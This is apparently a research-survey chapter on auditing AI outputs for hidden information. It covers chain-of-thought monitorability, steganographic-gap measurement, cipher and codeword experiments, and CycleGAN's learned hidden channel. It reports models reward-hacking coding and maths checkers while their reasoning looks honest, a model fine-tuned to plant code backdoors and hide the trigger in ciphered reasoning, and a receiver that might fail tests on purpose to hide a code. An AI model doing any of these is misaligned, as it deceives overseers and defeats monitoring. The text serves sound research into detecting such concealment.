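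Some estimates fail because numerical precision is limited. Two normally distributed variables with a correlation of 0.999999 have a mutual information of 6.56 nats. At higher values, the correlation is so close to 1 that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic has trouble telling the two apart.

Critic-based estimators failed completely on small colour photographs paired by category, but came within 0.05 nats of the true value once a neural network had reduced each photograph to a short list of features. Foresti and colleagues therefore recommend compressing data first, which is risky in an audit for hidden information. The features kept the category, which was all the paired photographs shared, but a network that summarises what a picture shows may well discard a faint signal in the pixels. By the data processing inequality, no estimator could then recover that signal from the features.

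Even on the compressed photographs, one distance-based method was almost exactly right, while another had an error equal to the true value at every level, as if it always returned zero. An auditor using only the second method would have concluded that the pictures shared no information.

When the true value is unknown, the auditor can at least check an estimate for consistency. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) recommends repeating the estimate on smaller subsets of the data to see whether it changes with sample size, stopping the critic's training early, and reporting a confidence interval. The auditor can also run the estimator on shuffled pairs, for which the result should be zero. These checks can reveal an unstable estimate, but they can't reveal a code that the critic misses entirely, because the estimate will then be stable at zero.

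### Measuring what a model's reasoning reveals

Many language models write a chain of thought before they answer, and a second model can monitor this reasoning for signs of cheating. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, asked how much information the reasoning carries about the answer. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning, A the answer that follows, and Y whether the answer cheats. The source in this test is the answer, and the quantity of interest is I(A;Z|X), the information the reasoning gives about the answer beyond what the prompt already gives.

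If cheating is a property of the answer and the prompt, the total splits in two:

I(A;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(A;Z|Y,X)

If the left-hand side is zero, so is the information about cheating, and reading the reasoning can't help a monitor. Information in the reasoning is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because it can all belong to the last term. For example, the reasoning might show which variable names a program will use but not whether the program cheats. High accuracy also takes a lot of information. If both answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely given the prompt, Fano's inequality requires at least 0.53 bits for 90% accuracy and 0.92 bits for 99%.

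A real monitor can fail even if the reasoning carries information about cheating. The paper describes two kinds of failure: the monitor may not interpret the reasoning correctly (an information gap), or it may interpret the reasoning correctly but still misjudge whether the answer involves cheating (elicitation error).

#### The estimator and the training runs

The researchers used a version of InfoNCE that doesn't need a trained critic. The model answers each prompt 16 times, with new reasoning each time. For each answer a, the estimator compares its probability after the model's actual reasoning z with its average probability after all 16 pieces of reasoning:

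ln p(a|z,x) − ln [ (1/16) Σ p(a|zₖ,x) ]

The result can't exceed ln 16 ≈ 2.77 nats, or 4 bits. The researchers then divided it by the length of the answer and used it as a reward in training.

They trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on three tasks that allowed cheating. In the coding task, a program could pass by hard-coding the answers to two visible tests. In the maths task, the checker accepted any negative number. The third task was to translate mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the checker accepted meaningless statements as long as they compiled. Examples in the coding task and hints in the maths task somewhat encouraged the models to cheat. Some runs also rewarded reasoning that the monitor rated as honest.

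The table shows the results at the end of training. The last column, calculated from the cheating rates, is the accuracy of a monitor that always gives whichever verdict is more often right.

| Task and reward | Information estimate | Answers that cheat | Monitor accuracy | Best fixed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: task only | 0.002 | 96% | 92% | 96% |
| Coding: task and monitor | 0.004 | 72% | 28% | 72% |
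| Coding: task, monitor and information | 0.030 | 12% | 89% | 88% |
| Maths: task only | −0.116 | 99% | 32% | 99% |
| Maths: task and monitor | −0.160 | 97% | 6% | 97% |
| Maths: task, monitor and information | 0.069 | 1% | 94% | 99% |
| Lean: task only | 0.019 | 85% | 16% | 85% |
| Lean: task and monitor | 0.023 | 98% | 1% | 98% |
| Lean: task, monitor and information | 0.059 | 26% | 51% | 74% |

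The information reward greatly reduced cheating. The maths and Lean runs also show that a model can learn to cheat while its reasoning looks honest, even when nothing in its training rewards fooling the monitor.

The evidence that the reward made the reasoning easier to monitor is weaker. Anwar and colleagues cite the monitor's higher accuracy, but in only one of the nine rows was the monitor more accurate than always giving the same verdict, whichever was more accurate, and then by about one percentage point. Accuracy may have risen mostly because the models cheated less and the monitor usually judged them honest. A separate rating, from 0 to 4, of how completely the reasoning explained the answer is better evidence. The rating was 2.6 for coding and 2.5 for Lean with the information reward, compared with 0.8 and 1.0 with training on the task alone.

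The estimates are also hard to interpret as amounts of information. The maths estimates fell below zero, though mutual information can't be negative, and dividing by length means they no longer measure bits per answer. In the coding task, adding the monitor reward doubled the estimate from 0.002 to 0.004, while monitor accuracy fell from 92% to 28%.

#### Copied answers and encoded reasoning

A model could raise its score by copying its answer into the reasoning. With the information reward, 53% of the Lean reasoning contained the complete answer, compared with none in runs that rewarded only correct translations. When the researchers removed the copied passages and reran the monitor, its accuracy changed by less than two percentage points on every task. They suggest the Lean model was using its reasoning to draft the answer.

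Encoded reasoning is a more serious problem for the estimator. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded a smaller model for solving simple equations while writing reasoning that made the monitor expect a wrong answer. Without the information reward, the model left out steps. Of the five runs with the reward, one produced clear reasoning that no longer fooled the monitor, three mixed missing steps with errors that the model ignored when it answered, and one produced text that the monitor couldn't follow. That last run had by far the highest information estimate.

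The estimate was high because it came from the model's own probabilities, so it counted anything in the text that the model could use to predict its answer. The model also did very badly at solving the equations in that run, so the run isn't evidence that it could do arithmetic in code. Anwar and colleagues suggest using another model's probabilities, such as the monitor's. The estimate would then count only information that the monitor can use, so reasoning that only the original model can decode would score low.

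## Comparing a reader who may know the code with one who does not

A measure that counts only the information a monitor can use must depend on the reader. Mutual information does not, so it also counts information the monitor cannot extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but a reader without that power learns nothing about the plans.

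Mutual information can also understate what a reader can learn. In the complaint example with the one-time key, I(S;Z) was zero, although an accomplice with the key could easily read the number.

### Usable information

Xu and colleagues start from a class of readers, R, such as all the predictors that one kind of neural network can represent. Each reader r assigns a probability to every possible source, either after seeing the output or without it. The lowest average loss that any reader in the class can achieve then takes the place of entropy:

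H_R(S) = min E[−log₂ r(s)]

H_R(S|Z) = min E[−log₂ r(s|z)]

The usable information is the difference between them:

I_R(Z→S) = H_R(S) − H_R(S|Z)

If R contains every possible reader, this quantity is ordinary mutual information. If R contains only linear regressions with a fixed spread of errors, it is proportional to the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for guessing the average and 1 for a perfect prediction.

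The class must meet a condition that Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance, which means that a reader can ignore the output and predict as if it weren't there. Without this condition, seeing an output could make even the best reader's predictions worse, and the usable information could be negative. Even with the condition, the usable information for a single output can be negative. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that this happens when a model would have predicted better by ignoring the input.

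Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase with processing, so the data processing inequality does not hold for it. Decrypting a message adds nothing to its mutual information with the opponent's plans, but it can make nearly all of that information usable when almost none was before. Usable information also depends on which variable is being predicted from the other, because encrypting a text with a public key is easy and recovering the text without the private key is hard.

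Usable information also has a conditional form, which *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes as the information usable beyond another variable. If that variable is the visible content, this form is the usable-information counterpart to hidden information.

Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that if the class of readers is not too complex and their log probabilities are bounded, the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N examples. This doesn't contradict the limit that McAllester and Stratos found for mutual information, because the estimate covers only readers in the class, and a more capable reader outside it might find more information.

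### The steganographic gap

In their formal account of steganography, Anwar and colleagues replace the log probability with any score the auditor cares about, such as accuracy. One reason is that probabilities from different language models are hard to compare, because they partly reflect style.

The auditor chooses a question with a known right answer, Y. Let X be what a reader has without the output, usually the question itself. The usable information is then the reader's gain from the output:

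I = (best average score with X and Z) − (best average score with X alone)

The auditor measures this gain for two readers. The receiver may know the code. The comparison reader, which Anwar and colleagues call the sentinel, should be about as capable but not know it. The steganographic gap is the difference between the two gains:

Δ = I_rec − I_sen

Dividing by the receiver's gain gives the normalised gap:

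1 − I_sen / I_rec

This is 0 if the comparison reader gains as much as the receiver, 1 if it gains nothing, and negative if it gains more. It is meaningful only if the receiver gains something.

The same text and readers can give different normalised gaps, depending on how the readers' gains are measured. The receiver gains 16 bits from the complaint summary that names the department and encodes the employee number in its synonyms, and the comparison reader gains 6. The gap is 10 bits, the same as the hidden information calculated earlier, and the normalised gap is 0.625. If the measure is instead how often each reader names the right employee, the receiver goes from almost never to always, while the comparison reader reaches only 1 in 1,024, and the normalised gap is 0.999.

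The gap between the two readers depends on what they do with a text, so it can in principle reveal a hidden message even when no statistical test could distinguish the text from ordinary writing. Measuring the gap also leaves the text unchanged. Anwar and colleagues consider this an advantage over tests that paraphrase the text, because paraphrasing may damage honest reasoning.

### Codewords for coin flips

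Anwar and colleagues tried the measure on a puzzle about a coin. The model is told whether each of up to eight flips landed on the same side as the one before, and must say which side the coin ended on. Without written reasoning, the small Qwen models tested did no better than chance.

The researchers trained three versions of one model. The first reasoned in plain words. The second wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. The third could also write "East" for heads and "West" for tails. Each model then answered the puzzle with and without a piece of reasoning. It had to reply immediately so that it could not work out the answer from scratch.

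Reasoning by the four-codeword model raised that model's own accuracy by 0.52, or 52 percentage points. The same reasoning raised the two-codeword model's accuracy by 0.37. The gap is therefore 0.52 − 0.37 = 0.15, and the normalised gap is

1 − 0.37 / 0.52 ≈ 0.29

The two-codeword model missed about 29% of the four-codeword model's benefit from the text. The model with no codewords gained only about 0.04, a normalised gap of 0.92. When a model read its own reasoning in both roles, the gap was close to zero, as it should be.

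Counting unknown codewords would not have predicted these results. The plain-word model also faced two unknown words when it read the two-codeword model's reasoning, but the normalised gap there was 0.70, not 0.29. One likely reason is that a reader who knows "Moon" can work out "West" from a step where the coin stays on the same side but the word switches between the two. Anwar and colleagues conclude that an auditor should measure a comparison reader's strength rather than infer it from how much of the codebook the reader knows.

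The gap shrank when the researchers made ordinary Qwen models think for longer about the two-codeword reasoning, and the models more often stated what the codewords meant. The researchers also trained a small model to reword the four-codeword reasoning so that both readers could use it. This raised the plain-word model's gain from 0.04 to 0.48, left the receiver's gain at 0.51, and reduced the normalised gap from 0.93 to 0.06. The rewording created usable information, as decryption does, by putting "heads" and "tails" back into the text.

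### Partly ciphered reasoning

In another experiment, Qwen2.5-14B wrote out its reasoning for school maths problems, and the researchers themselves hid some of the words using Rot13, a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. The receiver always saw the original, while the comparison reader saw the ciphered version. Since Rot13 doesn't change digits, the researchers first had the model spell out all the numbers.

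The original reasoning raised the receiver's accuracy from about 32% to 91%, a gain of about 59 percentage points. The table shows the results, in percentage points, for two comparison readers, one the same model as the receiver and the other Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model from the same family.

| Words in cipher | Same model: gain | Same model: gap | Smaller model: gain | Smaller model: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
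| None | 59.4 | −1.0 | 77.9 | −19.1 |
| 25% | 53.4 | 5.2 | 60.7 | −2.5 |
| 50% | 34.9 | 23.9 | 34.1 | 24.6 |
| 80% | 7.0 | 51.6 | 6.7 | 51.9 |
| All | 0 | 59.2 | 0 | 58.9 |

For the same model, the gap grows smoothly from about zero to the receiver's entire gain. With everything in cipher, the model's accuracy was 28%, lower than with no reasoning. Anwar and colleagues count this as a gain of zero, because a sensible reader would have ignored the text.

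The experiment shows that the measure changes with the amount of concealment. It doesn't test whether a model can hide anything, because the receiver never had to read the cipher.

The smaller model's gap was negative because it had more to gain from the reasoning than the receiver did. It could solve only 15% of the problems alone, but 93% when it could copy the answer from clear reasoning, which it did almost as well as any other model. This difference in ability can hide a real code. When a quarter of the words were in cipher, the gap was still slightly negative for the smaller model but positive for the evenly matched reader.

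### A model trained to write in cipher

The most realistic code came from GPT-4.1, which the researchers fine-tuned on reasoning written in a cipher that replaces pairs of letters with other pairs. The model had to solve programming problems while planting a backdoor, a flaw that only one secret input would trigger. The auditor had to identify that input. The researchers kept only cases where the input did not appear word for word in the reasoning.

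After 5,000 training examples, the fine-tuned model recovered the secret from its own reasoning 87% of the time, compared with less than 1% without that reasoning. The ordinary GPT-4.1 recovered it 80% of the time, a normalised gap of 0.10, while the more capable GPT-5 managed only 30%, a gap of 0.65. Anwar and colleagues suggest that models from the receiver's own family may share habits that help them read its cipher. GPT-4.1 may also have done well because the cipher left digits unchanged and the secret inputs contained many numbers.

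GPT-5 often returned an empty reply, perhaps because its safety training discourages it from handling obscured text. Its low score and normalised gap therefore reflect refusal as well as inability to read the cipher.

For GPT-5, the normalised gap rose from 0.32 after 2,000 examples to 1.00 after 6,000, but for GPT-5-mini it ended at 0.35, about where it had started. Anwar and colleagues report that the gap increased steadily with training, which does not match the GPT-5-mini result. The figure of 1.00 is also less impressive than it looks, because the receiver's own success had fallen to 23.5% by then, which reduced the gap before normalising from 56 percentage points to 23.5. All the success rates at 6,000 examples are multiples of 1/85, which would fit a test of only 17 problems with five runs each. An auditor should report the receiver's gain alongside the normalised gap, because when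 the gain is small, even a minor difference can produce a large ratio.

### A tone that anyone can read

In the loan task described earlier, the trained model's summaries contained hints of nationality in their tone. Anwar and colleagues used the trained model as the receiver and the original model as the comparison reader. Both predicted about 88% of decisions correctly from the summaries, but the original model gained slightly more from them. The gap was therefore negative, as it should be for a code that isn't private.

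The researchers also asked both models for the applicant's nationality. Neither model gained anything from the summary with any prompt the researchers tried, so the gap was again zero. But nationality determined every decision in this dataset, so a reader who knew that rule could turn an 88% accurate guess at the decision into an equally accurate guess at nationality. The summaries therefore carried information that both models failed to use. Because a gap of zero can mean either that both readers understood the text or that both missed something in it, the auditor needs to look at the two gains separately.

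In a later version of the loan task, the researchers planted six codes for nationality in the training data. Two used formatting, two used wording, and two changed what the summary said about the applicant. The receiver decided every case correctly. The comparison reader had trained on 1,500 ordinary summaries and was right on 68% of them, close to the roughly 70% possible without knowing nationality. The gap ranged from 27 to 52 percentage points across the six codes.

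### Choosing the comparison reader

The expected gap there is about 30 points, because a perfect receiver scores 100% and an uninformed reader about 70%. Two of the six codes gave gaps of around 50 points. In one of them, the summaries were longer and more hedged than those the comparison reader had trained on, and that reader approved applicants regardless of their finances. When the researchers asked it to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, so about 17 points of the gap had come from unfamiliar writing rather than the code.

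Rewriting didn't help with the other code, which added invented risk categories to the summaries of Welsh applicants. Anwar and colleagues regard the larger gap as genuine, because only the receiver knew to disregard the invented categories. The readers do differ, but part of the gap comes from misleading visible content rather than hidden information.

Formally, the two readers must do equally well on everything except the code. Anwar and colleagues give an example in which they don't. The source is 0 or 1, and the output is the source plus random noise. A reader who picks a sensible cut-off is right 69% of the time, and one who always answers "1" is right half the time, so there is a gap of 19 percentage points even though nothing is hidden. This example and the smaller Qwen model's results together show that a weak comparison reader can cause a false alarm if it is bad at using the text,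 or conceal a real code if it is bad at doing the task without it.

An auditor can check for this by giving both readers outputs that should contain no code, such as reasoning the model produced before the suspect training. If a gap appears there too, the readers are badly matched. It also helps to give the comparison reader more time, better prompts or practice on similar texts, because underestimating its gain makes the gap look too large. The gap will look too small if the auditor underestimates the receiver's gain, which might happen if the receiver detects signs of a test and fails on purpose. Anwar and colleagues propose keeping the comparison reader's identity secret, so that the receiver can't tell how poorly it must perform to hide the gap.

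The model's earlier version is the natural choice for a reader of equal ability, but it may already be able to read the code. In that case, the gap between the two readers will be near zero even though no person can follow the text. Cloud and colleagues found that a student picked up its teacher's hidden trait only when the two shared a base model, and GPT-4.1 read the cipher of a related fine-tuned model better than GPT-5 did. A model from another family is less likely to share the code, but its abilities will differ in other ways.

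Using several capable readers is the best available solution, because a gap that persists across them is unlikely to be due to one reader's weakness. If the purpose is to keep reasoning readable for people, the comparison reader should be a person, or a model that understands about as much as a person would. The result then shows whether people can use the text, which may matter more to a company than whether some other model can.

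### The question and the moment of the test

The result also depends on the question the auditor asks. Anwar and colleagues put reasoning about multiple-choice questions through Rot13 again, this time leaving the numbers as digits. Although every word was in cipher, the digits were enough to raise the comparison reader's accuracy in choosing the right answer by 24 percentage points, compared with 27 for the receiver. Half of the texts also contained an added sentence in which the model mentions that someone is evaluating it. The receiver correctly judged whether the sentence was there 87% of the time, while the comparison reader fell to chance. The same cipher therefore gave a normalised gap of about 0.09 for choosing the answer and 1.00 for detecting the sentence.

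In the complaint example, asking which department should handle the case would never expose an employee number. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of questions, there can be a hidden message that none of them reveals. Because adding questions can only reduce the number of messages that go undetected, they recommend basing the questions on specific threats. By design, the method does not detect hidden information unrelated to those threats, such as a watermark that identifies which company's model wrote a text.

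Missing context can also produce a gap of zero. Suppose the assistant scrambles the employee number with a value that exists only in the company's live system, and the auditor tests a copy without that value. Even the receiver can't recover the number during the test, although it can in the live system.

The comparison works only if the auditor can show the same output to both readers, check their responses without causing harm, and see the effect of the hidden information during the test. Written reasoning usually meets the first two conditions. The third fails if the receiver stores what it has learned and acts on it only after the test.

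### Why the researchers supplied the codes

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the code. In the coin-flip runs, the instructions listed the codewords, and training rewarded the model for using several of them, because otherwise it settled on one word for each side. Anwar and colleagues simulated concealment because they judged that language models were still at an early stage of being able to hide their reasoning. A known code also lets researchers check the measure, because they know roughly what the gap should be.

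An auditor with a suspect model has a harder task than the researchers, who knew what they had hidden and so could pick a reader who didn't know the code and a question that the code would help to answer. Codes that arise during ordinary training may also be noisier than planted ones, or combine several methods.

The loan task, which Farquhar and colleagues designed, partly tests this. Anwar and colleagues report that the model in that earlier work first used a tone that anyone could read, then moved to a private code after much longer training, with a positive gap between the trained model and the original. When Anwar and colleagues tried the task themselves, training became unstable before their model reached that stage.

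## Round trips between images: how CycleGAN hid its source

During ordinary training, CycleGAN, a system that translates images from one style into another, developed its own code for hiding details of one image in another, and a round trip exposed it. The system turned an aerial photograph (the source S) into a street map (the output Z). When it turned the map back into a photograph, the result included details of the original that nobody could see in the map.

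### Two generators and a round-trip loss

Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, designed CycleGAN to translate between two collections of images that have no matching pairs, such as landscape photographs and paintings by Monet. It trains four neural networks at once. When translating between photographs and maps, generator G turns a photograph x into a map G(x), and generator F turns a map y into a photograph F(y). Two discriminators learn to tell real maps and photographs from generated ones. A generator's loss goes up when a discriminator classifies its images as fake.

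Discriminators can't make a translation faithful on their own. If G turned every photograph into a realistic map of some other place, the maps would still look right as a collection. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a cycle-consistency loss:

L_cyc = E‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁ + E‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁

The first term is the average pixel-by-pixel difference between a photograph and the version produced by converting it to a map and back. The second term is the same measure for maps converted to photographs and back. This loss had ten times the weight of the discriminators' losses. It was meant to make G put enough of the scene into the map for F to rebuild the photograph.

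The rebuilt images were often close to the originals, even though aerial photographs contain much more varied information than maps. Zhu and colleagues reported this without explaining how it was possible. The likely explanation is that F, a co-trained reconstructor, learns alongside the network whose output it reads, so the two can develop a private code.

### Dots on a roof

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained a CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. They then gave it a photograph it had not trained on, which showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the roof as solid grey, but the photograph rebuilt from that map had the dots back in the right places. They got similar results with nearly every photograph they tried, and with other datasets.

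F had not seen the photograph before, so it could not have memorised the dots, and it could not have inferred their positions from a grey patch. Its only input was the map, so the map must have contained those positions. Chu and colleagues ran four tests to find out where in the map they were hidden.

"CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography" first amplified the contrast between nearby pixels in a generated map and a real one. Areas of the generated map that had looked blank contained a fine texture, which stood out in comparison with the real map. This only suggested hidden information, since a generator could also leave a texture that means nothing.

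Next, they tested whether F was using the texture. They added random noise z to the map and measured how much the rebuilt photograph changed, averaged over 50 photographs:

V = E‖F(G(x) + z) − F(G(x))‖₁

Each colour value in an ordinary image has 256 levels. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 levels, too faint to see, brought V almost to its maximum. Smooth noise, which shifts neighbouring pixels together, had little effect.

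Smooth noise changes the shade of a whole area but hardly affects the differences between adjacent pixels, while ordinary noise scrambles them. Since F still worked with smooth noise but failed with ordinary noise, it must have relied mostly on faint pixel-to-pixel differences, and much less on the shapes and colours that a person sees. Unfamiliar input alone doesn't explain the failure, because smooth noise also makes a map unfamiliar.

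A signal this faint can carry a lot of information. If each of the three colour values of every pixel in a 256 × 256 map could take either of two adjacent levels, the map could hold 196,608 bits, or about 25 kilobytes.

The third test was to save the map as a JPEG, a format that shrinks files by discarding fine detail. This destroyed the reconstruction. Like the postal censor's rewording, compression mostly preserves the visible content and changes the rest. But the test shows only that F could no longer decode the signal. A reconstructor trained on compressed maps might still have recovered some of it.

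Finally, Chu and colleagues edited the source. They pasted a tree onto a field in one place, then in another, and translated both edited photographs. Subtracting the original map left the change that each tree had caused, Δ₁ and Δ₂. When they added both changes to the original map, F produced a photograph with both trees:

F(G(x) + Δ₁ + Δ₂) ≈ the photograph with two trees

This is the most direct evidence of the four, because it traces a known change from the source through the map to the reconstruction. But the code was complex. Each tree changed pixels far from its own position, although F could still reproduce the tree when the researchers masked those pixels. Adding Δ₁ to a completely different map did not reliably produce a tree, so an auditor couldn't work out the code from one map and apply it to the rest.

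### Why the training rewarded a hidden channel

Many photographs fit the same map, because a map doesn't show the colour of a roof or the position of every tree. If F nevertheless rebuilds the photograph exactly, then H(S|Z) = 0, and the definition of hidden information reduces to

I(S;Z|V(Z)) = H(S|V(Z))

Exact reconstruction requires the map to contain, in hidden form, every detail of the photograph that can't be inferred from what the map visibly shows. The actual reconstructions were only nearly exact, so they required somewhat less hidden information.

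A small example shows how the loss encourages this. Suppose roofs are black (0) or white (1) equally often, and maps show both as grey. If the grey is identical for both, F is off by 0.5 on average, whatever shade it outputs. With a weight of ten, this error adds 5 to the loss. If G makes the grey one level lighter for white roofs, F can recover every roof's colour, which removes the 5 from the loss.

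The discriminator would have to detect the difference in shade to prevent this. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) point out in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* that this is hard for a network that is never given a real and a generated map of the same place.

CycleGAN's code is therefore a trained code, like those in the first section. The cycle-consistency loss supplies the reward, and the discriminator supplies the penalty.

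Both generators contributed to the code. Chu and colleagues searched for small changes to a map that would make F produce a photograph of their choice, and found them for virtually any map. The changes needed became smaller as training went on, so F was learning to respond to fainter signals. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of unexpected behaviour in AI systems, describes the case as collusion.

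CycleGAN may hide information even when there is no mismatch in information between the two kinds of image. Bashkirova and colleagues trained it to translate between two computer-generated actors performing the same actions, so that each image had exactly one counterpart. The round trip was still much more sensitive to faint noise than that of a version trained to withstand it, which they took as a sign of hidden information. But sensitivity alone is weak evidence, because UNIT, another translation system, was also very sensitive to noise in their tests when it started with the simpler kind of image, where the round trip doesn't need a hidden channel.

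### A perfect return from a wrong picture

The round trip can succeed even when the translation is wrong. In one example from Bashkirova and colleagues, CycleGAN translated a street scene from a video game into a map that marks each type of object with a colour. It marked a car as part building and part tree, then rebuilt the car perfectly. In a microscopy example from *Focus on Content not Noise* (Utz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), CycleGAN generated a microscope image from a mask, a drawing that marks the position of each cell nucleus. Only one nucleus was visible in the image, but the system recovered almost the entire mask.

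An accurate round trip between networks trained together therefore does not prove that the output is faithful. If the reconstruction contains details that are not visible in the output, that is a sign of hidden information.

An auditor can measure the problem by removing the fine variation before the return trip. Bashkirova and colleagues did this by replacing every pixel of the object map with the nearest colour that real object maps use, which is like giving a prompt inverter a paraphrase. They compared F's error with and without this cleaning. A large gap between the two errors suggests that F was relying on something other than the visible colours, although some of the gap may arise because F never trained on cleaned maps.

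A reconstructor that never sees the pair's outputs during training does not learn the pair's private code. For trips in the other direction, Bashkirova and colleagues trained a separate network on real pairs of street scenes and object maps, then used it to label the scenes CycleGAN generated. They compared these labels with the network's labels for the corresponding real scenes, dividing the area where two labels overlap by the total area they cover. The average was 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match. This low score reflects how much a reader without the code could recover from the images, which CycleGAN's own round trip does not measure.

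### Noise and filters during training

Bashkirova and colleagues also tried two ways to stop CycleGAN from hiding information about the source image. The first added faint noise throughout training to every generated image before the return trip. The second added a discriminator that was given a photograph and its reconstruction together and trained to tell which was real. The table shows the gap in error after cleaning the colours and the sensitivity to noise, and lower is better for both.

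| Version | Game scenes: gap | Game scenes: sensitivity | Aerial photos: gap | Aerial photos: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CycleGAN | 27.4 | 447 | 21.8 | 251 |
| Trained with noise | 9.2 | 94 | 12.3 | 222 |
| Extra discriminator | 11.4 | 213 | 7.5 | 235 |

Both methods reduced the gap substantially, but neither closed it. The version with the extra discriminator still hid road markings, for example. The two measures can also give different results. On aerial photographs, the extra discriminator cut the gap by two-thirds but the sensitivity by only 6%. Low sensitivity after training with noise is hard to interpret, because a system can meet that training goal by learning a code that better withstands noise.

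Utz and colleagues wanted generated microscope images and matching masks to train a network that finds nuclei. They paired each image with the mask that came back from the round trip, so a hidden signal would produce labels for nuclei that the image didn't show. To prevent this, they filtered out the highest half of the image's frequencies, which contain the finest detail, before the return trip. The discriminators still saw the unfiltered image.

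They then tested the nucleus finder on real images. With the filter, the share of its detections that were correct rose from 74% to 94%, while the share of nuclei it found fell slightly, from 64% to 61%. The F1 score, which combines the two, rose from 69% to 74%, and from 43% to 67% under a stricter standard for matching outlines. On a more uniform set of images, where there was less hidden information to begin with, the gains were only 2 and 8 percentage points.

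These scores measure hiding only indirectly. A denoising network gave a slightly higher F1 score than the filter under the looser standard (74.7% compared with 74.0%), even though the returned masks still included some nuclei that the images didn't show. With the filter, the returned masks matched the images, but the images still didn't match the original masks.

### Giving the information another route

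*StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) made the hidden channel explicit to address a related problem. A generator may invent things that are common in one collection but have no counterpart in the other, such as place names on maps or tumours in brain scans. A small extra network marks the internal features that have no counterpart. During training, these features bypass the generated image and go straight to the return generator, while faint noise disrupts any signal hidden in the image.

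On scans of healthy brains, StegoGAN reduced falsely generated tumour pixels from 21.9 to 1.1 per 10,000. On French aerial photographs, the share of map pixels within 2 colour levels of the true value rose from 15% to 66%, while the share within 5 levels rose only from 58% to 75%. Much of the gain at 2 levels therefore came from correcting very small errors. Either the hidden signal or a slight colour cast could have caused errors of that size. None of these figures measures hidden information directly.

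An auditor can inspect the marked features, but they are a rough guide. On the French maps, they covered 81% of the area occupied by place names, but place names made up only 26% of the marked area. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which features have no counterpart is subjective, and that the system needs tuning to balance the two kinds of error.

Chu and colleagues had suggested a simpler route, adding an image channel to carry whatever the map can't show. Nisar, Feuerhake and Lampert (2026) tested this on kidney tissue in *DSA-CycleGAN*. Pathologists colour tissue with different stains, some of which show far fewer features than others. The researchers translated images of several stains into one standard stain, then used a network trained on that stain to find the kidney's filtering units.

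For the stains that show few features, the F1 score was 0.695 with the original CycleGAN and fell to 0.652 with the extra channel. One likely reason is that biological features that belonged in the image also went into the channel. Training with noise raised the score to 0.709, and the researchers' method raised it to 0.730. Noise worked best between similar stains, where it raised the score from 0.852 to 0.872.

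The method penalises translated images that produce different activity inside a tissue-analysis network than real images do. A network of the same kind also does the final scoring, so the higher score may be partly due to images that suit such networks, and not only to less hidden information. All the translations looked realistic, so a person couldn't have ranked the methods by eye.

Newer systems still train on round trips. *UniCycleFlow* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a single network for both directions, and its tests include aerial photographs and maps. Its main measure is FID, which compares a collection of generated images with a collection of real ones and gives lower scores to closer matches. Its maps score 74.5 and CycleGAN's score 382.6, so the new maps look much more like real maps. However, FID can't show whether any of them contains a hidden copy of its photograph.

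## Round trips through text: explanations that rebuild a model's internal state

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, which uses a round trip through English instead of images. They trained one model to describe another model's hidden state in words and a second to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone. As in CycleGAN, the two networks train together and the loss depends on how accurately the second rebuilds the original, so the first could learn to hide information for the second in its descriptions.

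The aim is to let people read what a model represents but doesn't output. For example, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The explanation of its hidden state at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, and the model then ended the second line with "rabbit".

The source is a hidden state h, which researchers in this area call an activation. The output being audited is the explanation z, and its visible content is what an English speaker learns from reading it.

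### From activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt with a placeholder, and the activation takes the place of the placeholder's usual vector. It then writes four or five short snippets of text. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the explanation, and a learned linear step turns its own hidden state at the last token into an estimate of the activation, AR(z). The training loss is the average squared distance between the two:

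L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation, so always guessing h̄ gives an FVE of 0. If the average squared distance from the true activations is 0.5 for h̄ and 0.15 for the reconstructions, the FVE is 0.7.

Untrained copies produce nonsense, because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word. Training therefore begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce these lists from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the lists. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

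The main training then repeats these steps:

1. Collect a batch of activations from the target model as it processes ordinary text.
2. Have the verbalizer write several explanations of each one.
3. Have the reconstructor rebuild the activation from each explanation, and measure the error.
4. Adjust the verbalizer to make the explanations with smaller errors more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from its writing after the warm start.
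5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce its error on the same explanations.

Each doubling of the number of training steps raises the FVE by about the same amount. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

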